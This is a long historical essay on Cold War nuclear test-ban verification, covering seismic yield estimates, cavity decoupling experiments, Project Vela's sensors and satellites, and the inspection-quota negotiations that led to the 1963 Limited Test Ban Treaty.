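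A rough calculation shows how these errors multiply. Under Romney's formula, a 5 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 4.4. If 20,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, about 8,600 are at least as large as that explosion. At the site that the Soviet Union later used for most of its underground tests, a 5 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 5.0. If 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, rather than 20,000, only about 800 worldwide are at least that large. The two corrections together cut the number of earthquakes that must be told apart from a 5 kt explosion by about nine-tenths. The methods of identification that dealt with the rest came too late for the negotiations.

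Romney had usable records from three nuclear explosions, all at one site and in one kind of rock, so his error does not show that he was dishonest. But his ranges understated the uncertainty, because they did not allow for the possibility that results from Nevada would not hold elsewhere.

### How large is an explosion of magnitude 4.75?

The conversion from magnitude to yield mattered because in 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or above. The formulas below relate the magnitude $m$ to the yield $Y$ in kilotons, using logarithms to base 10. They give very different yields for $m = 4.75$.

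| Formula | Where it comes from | $\log Y$ at $m = 4.75$ | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log Y$ | Romney's apparent relation around 1960 | $0.85 \div 0.667 = 1.275$ | about 19 kt |
| $m = 3.92 + 0.81\log Y$ | Nevada, in wet tuff, reported in 1981 | $0.83 \div 0.81 = 1.02$ | about 10 kt |
| $m = 4.45 + 0.75\log Y$ | Main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, reported in 1992 | $0.30 \div 0.75 = 0.40$ | about 2.5 kt |

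American officials in 1960 believed that a limit of seismic magnitude 4.75 would let the Soviet Union test weapons larger than the Hiroshima bomb. At the main Soviet site, it would actually have allowed tests of up to about 2.5 kilotons, roughly a quarter of what it would have allowed in Nevada.

Part of the difference comes from the rock around the bomb. Hard, dense rock transmits the explosion's energy efficiently, while loose, porous material absorbs much of it as the pores collapse. American scientists later found that a test in alluvium, the loose sediment that fills desert valleys, produces a signal one-seventh as large as one in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, and one-fourteenth as large as one in granite. A violator might therefore choose alluvium, but the ground above would probably collapse and leave a visible hollow.

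The rest of the difference comes from the route the waves take. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is relatively hot and weakens passing waves more than the mantle beneath Kazakhstan does, so an explosion in Nevada produces a smaller signal at distant stations than the same explosion in Kazakhstan would. U.S. seismologists got their first clear evidence of such regional differences in December 1961, from a 3 kt explosion called GNOME in New Mexico salt. They had expected salt to give a signal about two and a half times weaker than tuff, but GNOME's signals were significantly larger than those of the 5 kt LOGAN explosion.

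An earlier clue came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the seismic waves matched those from a 5 kt nuclear explosion under RAINIER conditions. Richards and Zavales consider this entirely plausible, because both explosions would have a magnitude of about 4.5. But the American physicist Albert Latter did not accept the report at the time, because the Soviet side had given no confirmatory details. Seismic stations on neutral territory, or shared records, could have settled the matter.

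### Latter's big hole

The estimates so far had assumed that a tester would pack the bomb tightly into the rock, as the Americans had done in Nevada. Early in 1959 Albert Latter, Richard's brother and also a physicist at RAND, argued that a state could hide a test by hanging the bomb in the middle of a very large underground cavity, a method seismologists call decoupling.

When a bomb explodes packed tightly in rock, it crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock. This damaged zone pushes hard on the rock beyond it, producing strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the wall. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure stays too low to break the rock or make it flow. The wall moves outwards slightly and springs back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. The pressure depends on the energy released divided by the cavity's volume, so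 at a given depth a bomb with ten times the yield needs a cavity with ten times the volume.

Latter calculated that decoupling could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, or about 2.5 units of magnitude. An explosion that would normally register 4.75 would then register about 2.3, far below anything the proposed network could record. Only the very largest tests would remain detectable. The National Academies give the calculated factor as 100 or more, and a government panel under Lloyd Berkner, which reported in March 1959, thought a factor of ten was more likely.

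At the Conference of Experts, Bethe presented a paper arguing that decoupling would not work. He changed his mind, and late in 1959 he and Latter presented the theory to the technical working group in Geneva. Bethe remembered that the Russians "seemed stunned", because the idea implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet delegates asked why a country that seriously wanted a treaty would spend time and money on ways to break it. After several meetings they conceded that the theory was sound but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British then reported small TNT explosions in cavities, which seemed to support the theory.

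The Soviet question has a good answer, because anyone who designs a control system has to consider how a country might evade it. Teller had compared test monitoring to a contest between bootleggers and the police, in which the bootlegger has a great advantage. But calculating how much an underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion does not account for the need to dig the cavity, dispose of the rock and keep the work secret. In 1959 nobody had fired a nuclear device in such a cavity. The working group could not recommend any defence against this technique, known as decoupling. It ended without a joint statement and attached separate Soviet, British and American views to its report.

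## Project Vela, a government programme to detect nuclear tests, 1959–1971

When Hans Bethe and Albert Latter explained decoupling to Soviet scientists in Geneva late in 1959, the US government was already paying for research into better detection. Project Vela grew out of two panels that reported to James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, earlier that year. The physicist Lloyd Berkner led one, on improving the seismic network that the experts had designed in 1958. Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford University led the other, on detecting nuclear tests in space.

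### What the two panels recommended

Berkner's panel first met on 6 and 7 January 1959. Its members included Bethe, who favoured a test ban, and Carl Romney, whose earthquake estimates did much to discourage one. Killian wanted to know how the network could better distinguish earthquakes from explosions without more staffed control posts. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), the panel found four promising methods.

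The simplest improvement was to put about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Averaging many records cancels some of the background shaking, because the noise differs from one instrument to the next while the signal is nearly the same at all of them. If the noise at each instrument were independent, the gain would grow with the square root of the number of instruments, and ten times as many would make a signal stand out $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times better. But instruments packed into a square three kilometres wide pick up some of the same noise, so the panel expected a gain of only 1.5 to 2.5.

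The panel also proposed placing unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones, to fill in the 1,000 km grid of staffed posts. This would require about 35 unmanned stations for every staffed post. Each unmanned station would have $10,000 to $30,000 of equipment and need a maintenance visit every month or two. The panel's third proposal was to lower seismometers into holes several thousand feet deep, where they might detect signals ten times weaker.

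The last method used surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and arrive after the P-waves. The panel estimated conservatively that this method could identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more. The 1958 experts had not used surface waves, but comparing them with P-waves later became the most successful way of identifying explosions at long range.

Panofsky's panel recommended engineering work on a system to detect tests in space and more measurements of the natural radiation there. It stressed, in the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959), that this need was "independent of any pending decisions on the status of the nuclear test program". Even if tests in space remained legal, the United States would want to know about Soviet ones. Berkner's panel asked for its research to be a single package with central direction and funding, and for a test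 programme that would probably have to include nuclear explosions.

### From $0.7 million a year to a rate of $66 million

The Defense Department began the research programme on 2 September 1959 and assigned it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The government had created ARPA a year earlier, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* lists ARPA's three original tasks as space, missile defence and nuclear test detection. ARPA had no laboratories of its own, so it paid the Air Force, the weapons laboratories, universities and companies to do the work.

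Project Vela had three parts. Vela Uniform covered underground explosions, Vela Sierra used instruments on the ground to look for explosions high above it, and Vela Hotel put detectors on satellites.

Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Eisenhower announced a major expansion in May 1960, and Richards and Zavales report that the government did appropriate and spend seismology money on the scale the panel recommended. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, put spending at $10 million in the programme's first fiscal year and at a rate of about $66 million in its second, which made it the largest earth-science project in the country.

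That rate probably did not last. The National Research Council puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $20 million a year. Part of the difference may be that Bates's figure included experimental explosions, and the government postponed the nuclear ones. The Soviet Union had protested that the United States could use them to develop weapons. It had some reason to worry, since the Defense Department planned to add studies of weapons effects to the seismic experiments.

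### A standard seismograph in 125 places

Seismologists in 1959 could not easily compare records from different countries, because stations used different instruments and many had never calibrated them. As a result, few of the stations that recorded the 1958 Nevada tests could supply a magnitude.

Vela paid the US Coast and Geodetic Survey to install the same seismographs around the world. The resulting World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network grew to about 125 stations, most outside the United States. Each recorded continuously on photographic paper in a standard format, so a seismologist could compare a tremor in Peru with one in Turkey without first working out how the two instruments differed.

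Six of the network's new stations and one Swedish station recorded the first Soviet underground test, which took place on 11 October 1961 and had a magnitude of about 4.8. A Swedish analysis apparently identified it as nuclear, but few people outside the field noticed. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced a Soviet underground test on 2 February 1962, newspapers called it the first, and most reference lists omitted the earlier explosion until the 1980s. Test-ban supporters who praised the quick identification in February did not know that seismologists had already recorded a smaller test at the same site.

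Vela also built seven arrays (closely spaced groups of seismometers) in the United States, following the pattern the 1958 experts had recommended. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, could apparently detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 2,000 miles away. American officials took magnitude 4 to correspond to a yield of 1 kt, but thought identification would not be reliable below about 5 kt.

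By 1962 better earthquake records had improved the outlook for monitoring more than any new instrument had. American estimates of the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union, each a possible false alarm, had rested on records from 1932 and 1936. Newer data cut the estimates from 100 to about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to 170 a year above magnitude 4. In August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year at or above magnitude 4.75 to remain unidentified.

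Borehole instruments also improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten, close to what Berkner's panel had hoped for. Seismometers on the ocean floor gave useful data too, and filtering the records from arrays made weak signals easier to see. But researchers also found that one explosion could send much stronger signals in some directions than in others, so a station that received a weak signal might badly underestimate the explosion's size.

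### GNOME and the 130-kilometre error

The GNOME explosion in New Mexico produced unexpectedly strong signals, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded them. This was good news for detection, but the explosion's location, as calculated from the same records, was badly wrong.

To locate an event, seismologists assume a place, a depth and a time, calculate when the waves should have reached each station, and adjust the assumptions until the calculated times match the recorded ones. The method depends on knowing how fast the waves travel. The GNOME test showed that their speed through the Earth's crust differs from region to region, and errors in the assumed speed can shift the calculated source sideways or downwards. The calculated depth for GNOME was about 130 km, although the bomb had exploded at about 350 metres.

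Nobody can drill to 130 km, so this depth would have marked GNOME as an earthquake. Under rules that the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960, inspectors could not visit any event deeper than 60 km, so they would have had no right to look for this nuclear explosion. The rules also limited any search to 200 square kilometres around the calculated location, roughly a circle with a radius of 8 km, and GNOME lay outside that area.

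Seismologists could correct such errors if they knew the wave speeds in the region, and the best way to measure those is to record an explosion whose exact position and time are known. Richards and Zavales ask how confident anyone could have been in corrections for a region without such data. In 1962 the United States had none from inside the Soviet Union, and money alone could not provide it because the measurements needed Soviet cooperation. Many people lost confidence in seismic monitoring after GNOME.

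### Measuring decoupling

Berkner's panel had examined Latter's proposal in March 1959. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (Berkner, 1959) reported that a cavity could weaken a seismic signal "by a factor of ten or more". The panel chose ten partly because one HARDTACK II explosion, EVANS, had given a signal ten times weaker than another of about the same yield, although nobody had tried to muffle it. The panel's theoretical estimate for a cavity in hard rock was about 700. At that factor, if the Geneva network could detect explosions down to 5 kt, a country could in principle hide one of $5 \times 700 = 3{,}500$ kt, or 3.5 megatons.

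The panel recognised that the size and cost of the hole would make this very difficult. If rock could withstand a pressure of 50 atmospheres without permanent damage, a 1 kt explosion would need a spherical cavity of 150,000 cubic metres, 66 metres across. At the same pressure, a 3.5-megaton explosion would need a sphere a kilometre across. The panel thought the best place to dig was a salt dome, a large underground body of salt, because water can dissolve the salt and carry it out. It estimated that a cavity for a 7 kt explosion would cost $4 million to $7 million and take six months to a year to dig.

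Project COWBOY, a series of chemical explosions in underground cavities that ended in March 1960, showed that decoupling worked but that it reduced the seismic signal by less than the factor of 300 Latter had predicted. Chemical explosions are much cooler than nuclear ones and release far more gas for the same energy, so COWBOY could not settle how well decoupling would work for a nuclear device.

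The nuclear experiments were slow to follow. Project DRIBBLE was to consist of six explosions, some with the device packed tightly in the salt and others in cavities, but it stopped for lack of money after exploratory drilling. When it resumed in September 1962, the planners expected a cavity for a 100-ton explosion to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig the cavity. The planned cost was $32 million per kiloton, while the panel had estimated about $1 million. This comparison exaggerates the panel's error, because a larger experiment would spread its fixed costs over more kilotons. Still, it is hard to see how a country could have done the same work quickly and in secret.

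The Americans eventually made the cavity with a nuclear explosion. On 22 October 1964 they fired SALMON, a 5.3 kt device packed tightly in a salt dome in Mississippi, which melted and pushed back the salt around it. On 3 December 1966 they fired STERLING, a 0.38 kt device, in the cavity SALMON had left. STERLING's seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed explosion of the same yield would have produced. This was a reduction of about 1.8 units of magnitude, compared with the 2.5 that Latter had calculated.

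STERLING confirmed that a cavity can hide a nuclear test, which Soviet scientists had doubted in 1959. It also showed that the effect was about a quarter of what theory had predicted, at least for a small device in salt. The Americans had made the cavity with the SALMON explosion, which seismographs could easily detect, so the same method would not help a country trying to test in secret. Congress had none of this evidence when it debated a test ban. In March 1963 Romney told members that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

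### Looking for explosions in space

Above the atmosphere there is no air to carry a blast wave or form the usual fireball. A bomb there gives off most of its energy as X-rays, which travel unimpeded until they hit something. Vela Sierra looked for the effects of these X-rays from the ground. *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian* (1959) explained that the X-rays would make the upper atmosphere glow, and that ground stations could detect this glow and the bomb's own light from explosions up to 100,000 km away, probably even through cloud.

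A tester could shield the bomb to block the X-rays, though hiding the light would be harder. Panofsky's group therefore wanted a second kind of evidence, such as a radar echo, a radio pulse or a disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field, before anyone called a flash a nuclear test. It saw a special problem with explosions at altitudes between 50 and 200 km, because the curve of the Earth might hide them from all but one station.

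Vela Hotel put the instruments in space. In the summer of 1959, American, British and Soviet scientists agreed in Geneva that five or six satellites would be enough. Time reported that each would weigh several thousand pounds. The first Vela satellites weighed a little over 400 pounds each. They flew in pairs about 100,000 km up, on opposite sides of the Earth, and carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. Solar flares also produce X-rays, but these build up over minutes, while a bomb's X-rays arrive in a single burst with the gamma rays, followed by the slower neutrons. According to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023), the Los Alamos laboratory made the sensors and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, made the electronics that processed their signals.

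The first Vela launch was on 16 October 1963, according to Sandia Lab News and the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*. The three governments had signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October, so the United States agreed to ban tests in space before it had any Vela satellites in orbit to watch for them. DARPA's web page *Vela* wrongly dates the launch to three days after the signing.

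The United States therefore signed a ban on tests in space before any Vela satellite was in orbit. In 1961, Fisk had told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that the American detection system had "essentially no capability" above an altitude of 30 to 50 km and would miss even a megaton explosion at extreme altitude (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). By 1963, experimental detectors had flown on other satellites, and the Air Force had a contractor building the Vela spacecraft. The United States could expect to have the sensors before the Soviet Union could gain much from cheating.

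DARPA also describes the first satellites as designed to watch for explosions in the atmosphere. But according to Sandia Lab News, the fourth pair, launched in April 1967, was the first that could look down at the Earth. These satellites carried bhangmeters, fast light sensors that can record the double flash of a nuclear fireball. For the first three and a half years of the treaty, the United States monitored the atmosphere by older methods, such as detecting debris and sound.

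The satellites were designed to last six months, and even the least successful of the original ones lasted ten times as long. ARPA handed the programme to the Air Force in March 1971, and the Air Force switched off the last satellite in 1984. The most disputed signal came on 22 September 1979, when a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, a former head of ARPA, judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. Robert Sproull, who succeeded Ruina at ARPA, believed that it was a South African test and that officials had picked the panel to say otherwise (DARPA interview, *Dr. Robert Sproull*, 2006). No second kind of evidence settled the matter, the problem Panofsky's group had foreseen twenty years earlier.

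### What came in time for the treaty

| Date | Result or instrument | Relative to signature on 5 August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1960 | Chemical explosions in cavities (COWBOY) | Before |
| October 1961 | Standard seismographs record a Soviet underground test | Before |
| December 1961 | GNOME gives strong signals and a wrong depth | Before |
| 1962 | Lower Soviet earthquake counts, better signals from boreholes | Before |
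| June 1963 | First large published comparison of surface waves from earthquakes and explosions | Two months before |
| October 1963 | First Vela satellites, watching space | Ten weeks after |
| December 1966 | Nuclear measurement of decoupling (STERLING) | Three years after |
| April 1967 | Vela satellites that watch the atmosphere | Nearly four years after |

Vela's researchers answered the easier questions first. By the summer of 1963, officials knew that distant stations could detect underground tests and that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for tests than they had feared. They still had no proven way to identify the events that remained ambiguous, and they had not measured decoupling in a nuclear test. Opponents of a total ban concentrated on these two gaps.

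People who want governments to develop verification for AI before any agreement exists have called for a programme like Vela. Several of its strengths were deliberate. The government funded research while negotiators were still arguing, backed several kinds of sensor at once, and tested the evasion method that worried it most. The standard seismographs produced data that scientists outside the military could use. Because the United States wanted to follow Soviet weapons development with or without a treaty, the work continued after the test-ban talks failed.

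Vela also had unplanned benefits. The standard network let geologists locate earthquakes precisely and work out which way the faults had slipped. In the mid-1960s Lynn Sykes used its records to show that the sea floor was moving apart at the mid-ocean ridges, which became important evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. Because the negotiators had not banned underground tests, seismologists also had hundreds of explosions to study after 1963, and they learned a great deal from them.

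Funding and interest both declined. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $10 million in 1974, not adjusted for inflation. About fifteen years after the standard network began, a National Academies panel reported that the network's funding had been marginal for a decade and asked for at least $860,000 to keep it running.

Sproull, who took over ARPA in September 1963, later said that Vela Uniform had been "at that time irrelevant" to the treaty. In his view "nobody wanted an underground test ban, neither the Soviets nor the U.S.", and the long argument over how many inspections to allow did not matter. He was speaking more than forty years later, and had arrived after the treaty was signed. Richards and Zavales believe that Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a total ban. But even they say the Senate might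 have rejected one, however many inspections the two sides had agreed on.

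## How the limits of detection shaped the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1959–1963

In April 1959, five months before Project Vela began, President Eisenhower offered to keep working on a total test ban if Moscow stopped claiming a veto over inspections. Otherwise, his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1959) suggested leaving underground tests for later and starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 km, which needed only a simple control system and no automatic right to inspect suspicious sites. Eisenhower had approved this fallback in advance, as his acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, noted in *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*.

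Doubt about the sensors was only one reason for the offer. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, describes a similar plan that John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had promoted since January. McCone wanted underground testing to continue at least until the two sides had settled how to verify a ban on it. A partial ban therefore appealed both to people who distrusted the seismographs and to people who wanted to go on testing. Khrushchev rejected the offer, saying that the United States would simply test underground and in space, and that every kind of test could already be policed.

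### From a veto to a quota

In May 1959 Khrushchev made another concession, suggesting that the parties agree on a fixed number of inspections a year so that they would not have to vote on each one. He thought a small number would be enough to deter cheating.

American officials' estimates of how many inspections they needed varied widely. In June they heard that 100 a year would give a high probability of catching any violation. McCone objected that 100 would cover the events above 5 kt but only about 5 per cent of the smaller ones. In July the new White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that the chance of catching even one of a series of tests below 5 kt was negligible unless inspectors visited every Soviet event equivalent to half a kiloton, about 1,715 a year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

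These figures relied on the mistaken earthquake estimates of 1959. Soviet scientists had challenged the estimates, and some Air Force scientists had doubts too. But Burr and Montford report that the work was so highly classified that it took several years to find the error.

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests of seismic magnitude 4.75 or above, a threshold its experts estimated at about 20 kt. It also accepted a quota of inspections. Richards and Zavales say that the quota was probably 30 per cent of the unidentified events, while the documents in Burr and Montford's collection give 20 per cent. Both sources give a total of about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

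In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that neither side tested below it while their scientists did joint research on detection. Eisenhower agreed to a one-year pause in small tests, against the advice of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. He and Khrushchev were to settle the length of the pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. Two months later the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year that could not be vetoed.

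The United States also wanted 21 staffed control posts in the Soviet Union in the first phase, which would probably last four years. The Soviet Union offered 15 and wanted no inspections during that phase. A study for the Defense Department put the cost of the 21 posts at $1 billion to $5 billion, partly because it included large airfields and icebreakers to bring in supplies. Officials declared the study invalid a few weeks later. Some scientists were telling Congress that the planned network of 180 stations was far too small, according to a *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* (1960).

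### The end of the moratorium

President Kennedy's negotiators made modest concessions in the spring of 1961. They kept the magnitude 4.75 threshold, but said that the quota could fall from 20 inspections to as few as 12, and the number of control posts in the Soviet Union to 19. The Soviet Union would still accept only three inspections. It also complained that France, which had exploded its first bomb in February 1960, could keep testing for the West.

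All three powers had stopped testing late in 1958, and no control system monitored the pause. When Kennedy's advisers asked in April 1961 whether the Soviet Union was cheating, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, said that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck". On 28 August the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, offered to give up the threshold in exchange for more control posts or more inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere, which American acoustic sensors detected almost immediately.

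Kennedy and Macmillan responded on 3 September by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor with its own sensors. Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September, and on 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of at least 50 megatons. A panel under Hans Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary work for their test series during the pause in testing. The American laboratories were less ready, because the government had not let them buy even cable, in case the purchase suggested that it planned to test. The sensors detected the explosion at once, but they could not detect preparations for a test. In March 1962 the West therefore asked for regular declarations by heads of state that no preparations were under way, and for the right to inspect declared test sites.

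In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections. It proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans, monitored by national sensors, and a moratorium on underground tests until the parties agreed on controls. The West refused another moratorium because the last one had just ended without warning.

### Two drafts on one day

By the summer of 1962 Washington had reasons to reconsider a partial ban. Scientists warned that iodine-131 from the latest tests might be contaminating milk. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that under an atmospheric ban the United States could test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the negotiations, had decided that a total ban was unlikely. In interviews published by ADST, an oral-history organisation, he recalls drafting most of a limited treaty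 with help from his colleague Thomas Pickering.

On 27 August the United States and Britain presented drafts of a comprehensive test ban and a partial one. The comprehensive draft had no magnitude threshold. A commission of four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members would set standards for the seismic stations. Any event the stations could not positively identify as an earthquake would be open to inspection, up to an annual quota. The draft left the quota blank, but Western delegates said it would be lower than their previous range of 12 to 20.

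The partial draft was much shorter and set up no control system. A panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, judged that the United States could detect tests in the atmosphere and under water well enough, but would have difficulty with tests in space and in inland waters, so there were gaps even in the environments thought to be easy. For the comprehensive draft, the panel expected that underground explosions could be detected down to 1.5–3 kt in tuff and 10–20 kt in alluvium. Nitze said that tests below those limits would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapon design.

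The Soviet Union rejected the comprehensive draft because it allowed inspections and the partial one because it allowed underground tests. A month later, in a letter that Kennedy read aloud to his advisers, Khrushchev still linked a partial ban to a moratorium on underground tests (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*).

### Black boxes and inspections

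After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments wanted an agreement more than before. They discussed how many visits inspectors could make each year and how many sealed seismographs, known as "black boxes", would record automatically on Soviet territory. Three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested the boxes that September at one of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs. A sealed instrument would be harder for the host country to tamper with than a station run by its own staff, and it needed no resident foreigners. The Soviet government hoped that the boxes would replace both international control posts and inspections.

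On 19 December Khrushchev offered three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. He believed that Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. He also objected that the three proposed stations were outside the regions with the most earthquakes, so they would help detect events but do little to identify them as earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and visiting observers who would check the sealed seismometers by setting portable ones beside them. Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three stations.

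In January 1963 William Foster, who headed the American disarmament agency, met Soviet diplomats ten times, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side handed over a list of 73 existing seismic stations, and the two sides exchanged data on background noise. On 16 January, Foster said that his suggestions for black boxes in the United States implied nothing about the number of inspections, according to the declassified *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

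| Date | Inspections a year in the USSR, Western position | Soviet offer | Automatic stations in the USSR, Western position | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 | none proposed | none proposed |
| May 1961 | 12–20 | 3 | none proposed | none proposed |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 | none proposed | none proposed |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 | more than 3 | 3 |
| January 1963 | 8–10 (5 authorised in private) | 2–3 | 7 | 3 |

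The numbers of inspections and black boxes were easily confused. In February Khrushchev offered at most two or three of each, in a memorandum that a Soviet official read out (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the gap in early 1963 as three inspections against seven, but in Richards and Zavales's account of the January talks, three and seven are the numbers of black boxes. Goodby recalled that the official American position on inspections was "seven or eight" by then, so Daley's figure may be right for a slightly later date.

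Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to settle for five inspections. Foster's team asked the Soviet diplomats what an inspector would be allowed to do, hoping that generous terms would make a small number of inspections easier to defend. The diplomats refused to discuss it and ended the talks on 31 January. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

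### The treaty signed in Moscow

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. The CIA thought that he wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, isolate China and ease tension in Europe, which might let him cut defence spending. None of these motives depended on a change in detection technology.

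Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a total ban first. At their meeting on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew every earlier concession on inspections and compared the Western promise not to spy to a cat's promise to leave the bacon alone. Harriman's delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, but the hosts said that all their seismologists were unavailable. The negotiators turned to the partial draft of August 1962 and agreed on a text by 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

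The treaty's five articles, reprinted in Bechhoefer's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (1973), provide for no inspections, control posts, international body or duty to share data. Richards and Zavales explain that the parties assumed their own sensors would be enough to detect violations. Debris, sound and radio signals from most forbidden tests would reach foreign instruments without the tester's cooperation, although the Vela satellites were not yet in orbit. A clause on verification would also have reopened the argument about spying that had blocked a broader treaty.

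The drafters still had to define an underground test. Under a simple exemption, a government could have covered a bomb with a little dirt and called the explosion underground, so they banned any explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state that set it off. Foreign monitors could look for such debris without entering the country, so the rule also suited existing sensors. However, it affected countries unevenly. Bechhoefer notes that debris from a leaking test in the middle of Siberia was less likely to cross a border than debris from the same test in Panama. Disputes later arose over how to measure whether debris had crossed a border.

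The treaty gave a party that suspected cheating no right to request an inspection. It could complain, or withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had endangered its supreme interests. The White House insisted on a withdrawal clause because it expected the Senate to require one.

### What the Senate's approval cost

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had argued in April 1963 that only testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. They supported the treaty after Kennedy accepted four safeguards: the United States would run an extensive underground test programme, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing and improve its monitoring. According to Burr and Montford, the third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. Glenn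 Seaborg, McCone's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the concessions that won the military's support had seriously harmed disarmament.

Edward Teller told senators that ratification would give away the country's future safety. The director of the Livermore laboratory also opposed the treaty, while the director of Los Alamos supported it on condition that underground testing was vigorous. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so even a ban that allowed underground testing would have failed if fifteen of the senators who voted yes had voted no.

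### Why the ban stopped at the ground

The limits of seismic detection explain why the negotiators separated underground tests from the rest, but do much less to explain why the negotiators failed to agree on a number of inspections. In 1960, a quota of 20 per cent of unidentified events came to 20 inspections a year, which implied about 100 such events. By August 1962, after Vela research had led to revised estimates, American officials expected only 10 to 15 a year above the same magnitude. Twenty per cent of those would be two or three inspections a year, which was Khrushchev's figure.

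If a government hid one test among 100 ambiguous events, a quota of 20 random inspections would give a one in five chance of reaching the right site. With 15 ambiguous events, a quota of three would give the same chance, and eight to ten would give 53 to 67 per cent. The Americans could reply that their 1962 draft had dropped the threshold, so inspectors would have had to deal with many smaller events as well. Even a visit to the right site might find nothing, and Harold Brown had written in 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" probability of success. But this would have reduced the value of ten inspections as much as that of three.

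Fear of espionage probably kept down the number of inspections the Soviet Union would accept, but it cannot account for every refusal. The fear was real and had some basis. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, and in a closed White House meeting in January 1959 Eisenhower valued the chance to put "qualified observers" inside it. But the timing of the Soviet offers fits this explanation only loosely. The Soviet Union first offered three inspections two months after it shot down the U-2, withdrew them in 1961 and offered two or three again in 1962, so it could evidently tolerate a few. It also refused to accept more than three black boxes, which would have exposed far less than travelling inspectors.

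Opposition in the Senate and the weapons laboratories, by contrast, kept the number of inspections the United States demanded high. Goodby thought the Senate would not ratify a total ban with only three inspections but might accept five. This opposition became public in congressional hearings in March 1963, after the January talks had failed, but American negotiators had already been counting votes. Teller addressed a group of Republican congressmen on the day the talks ended.

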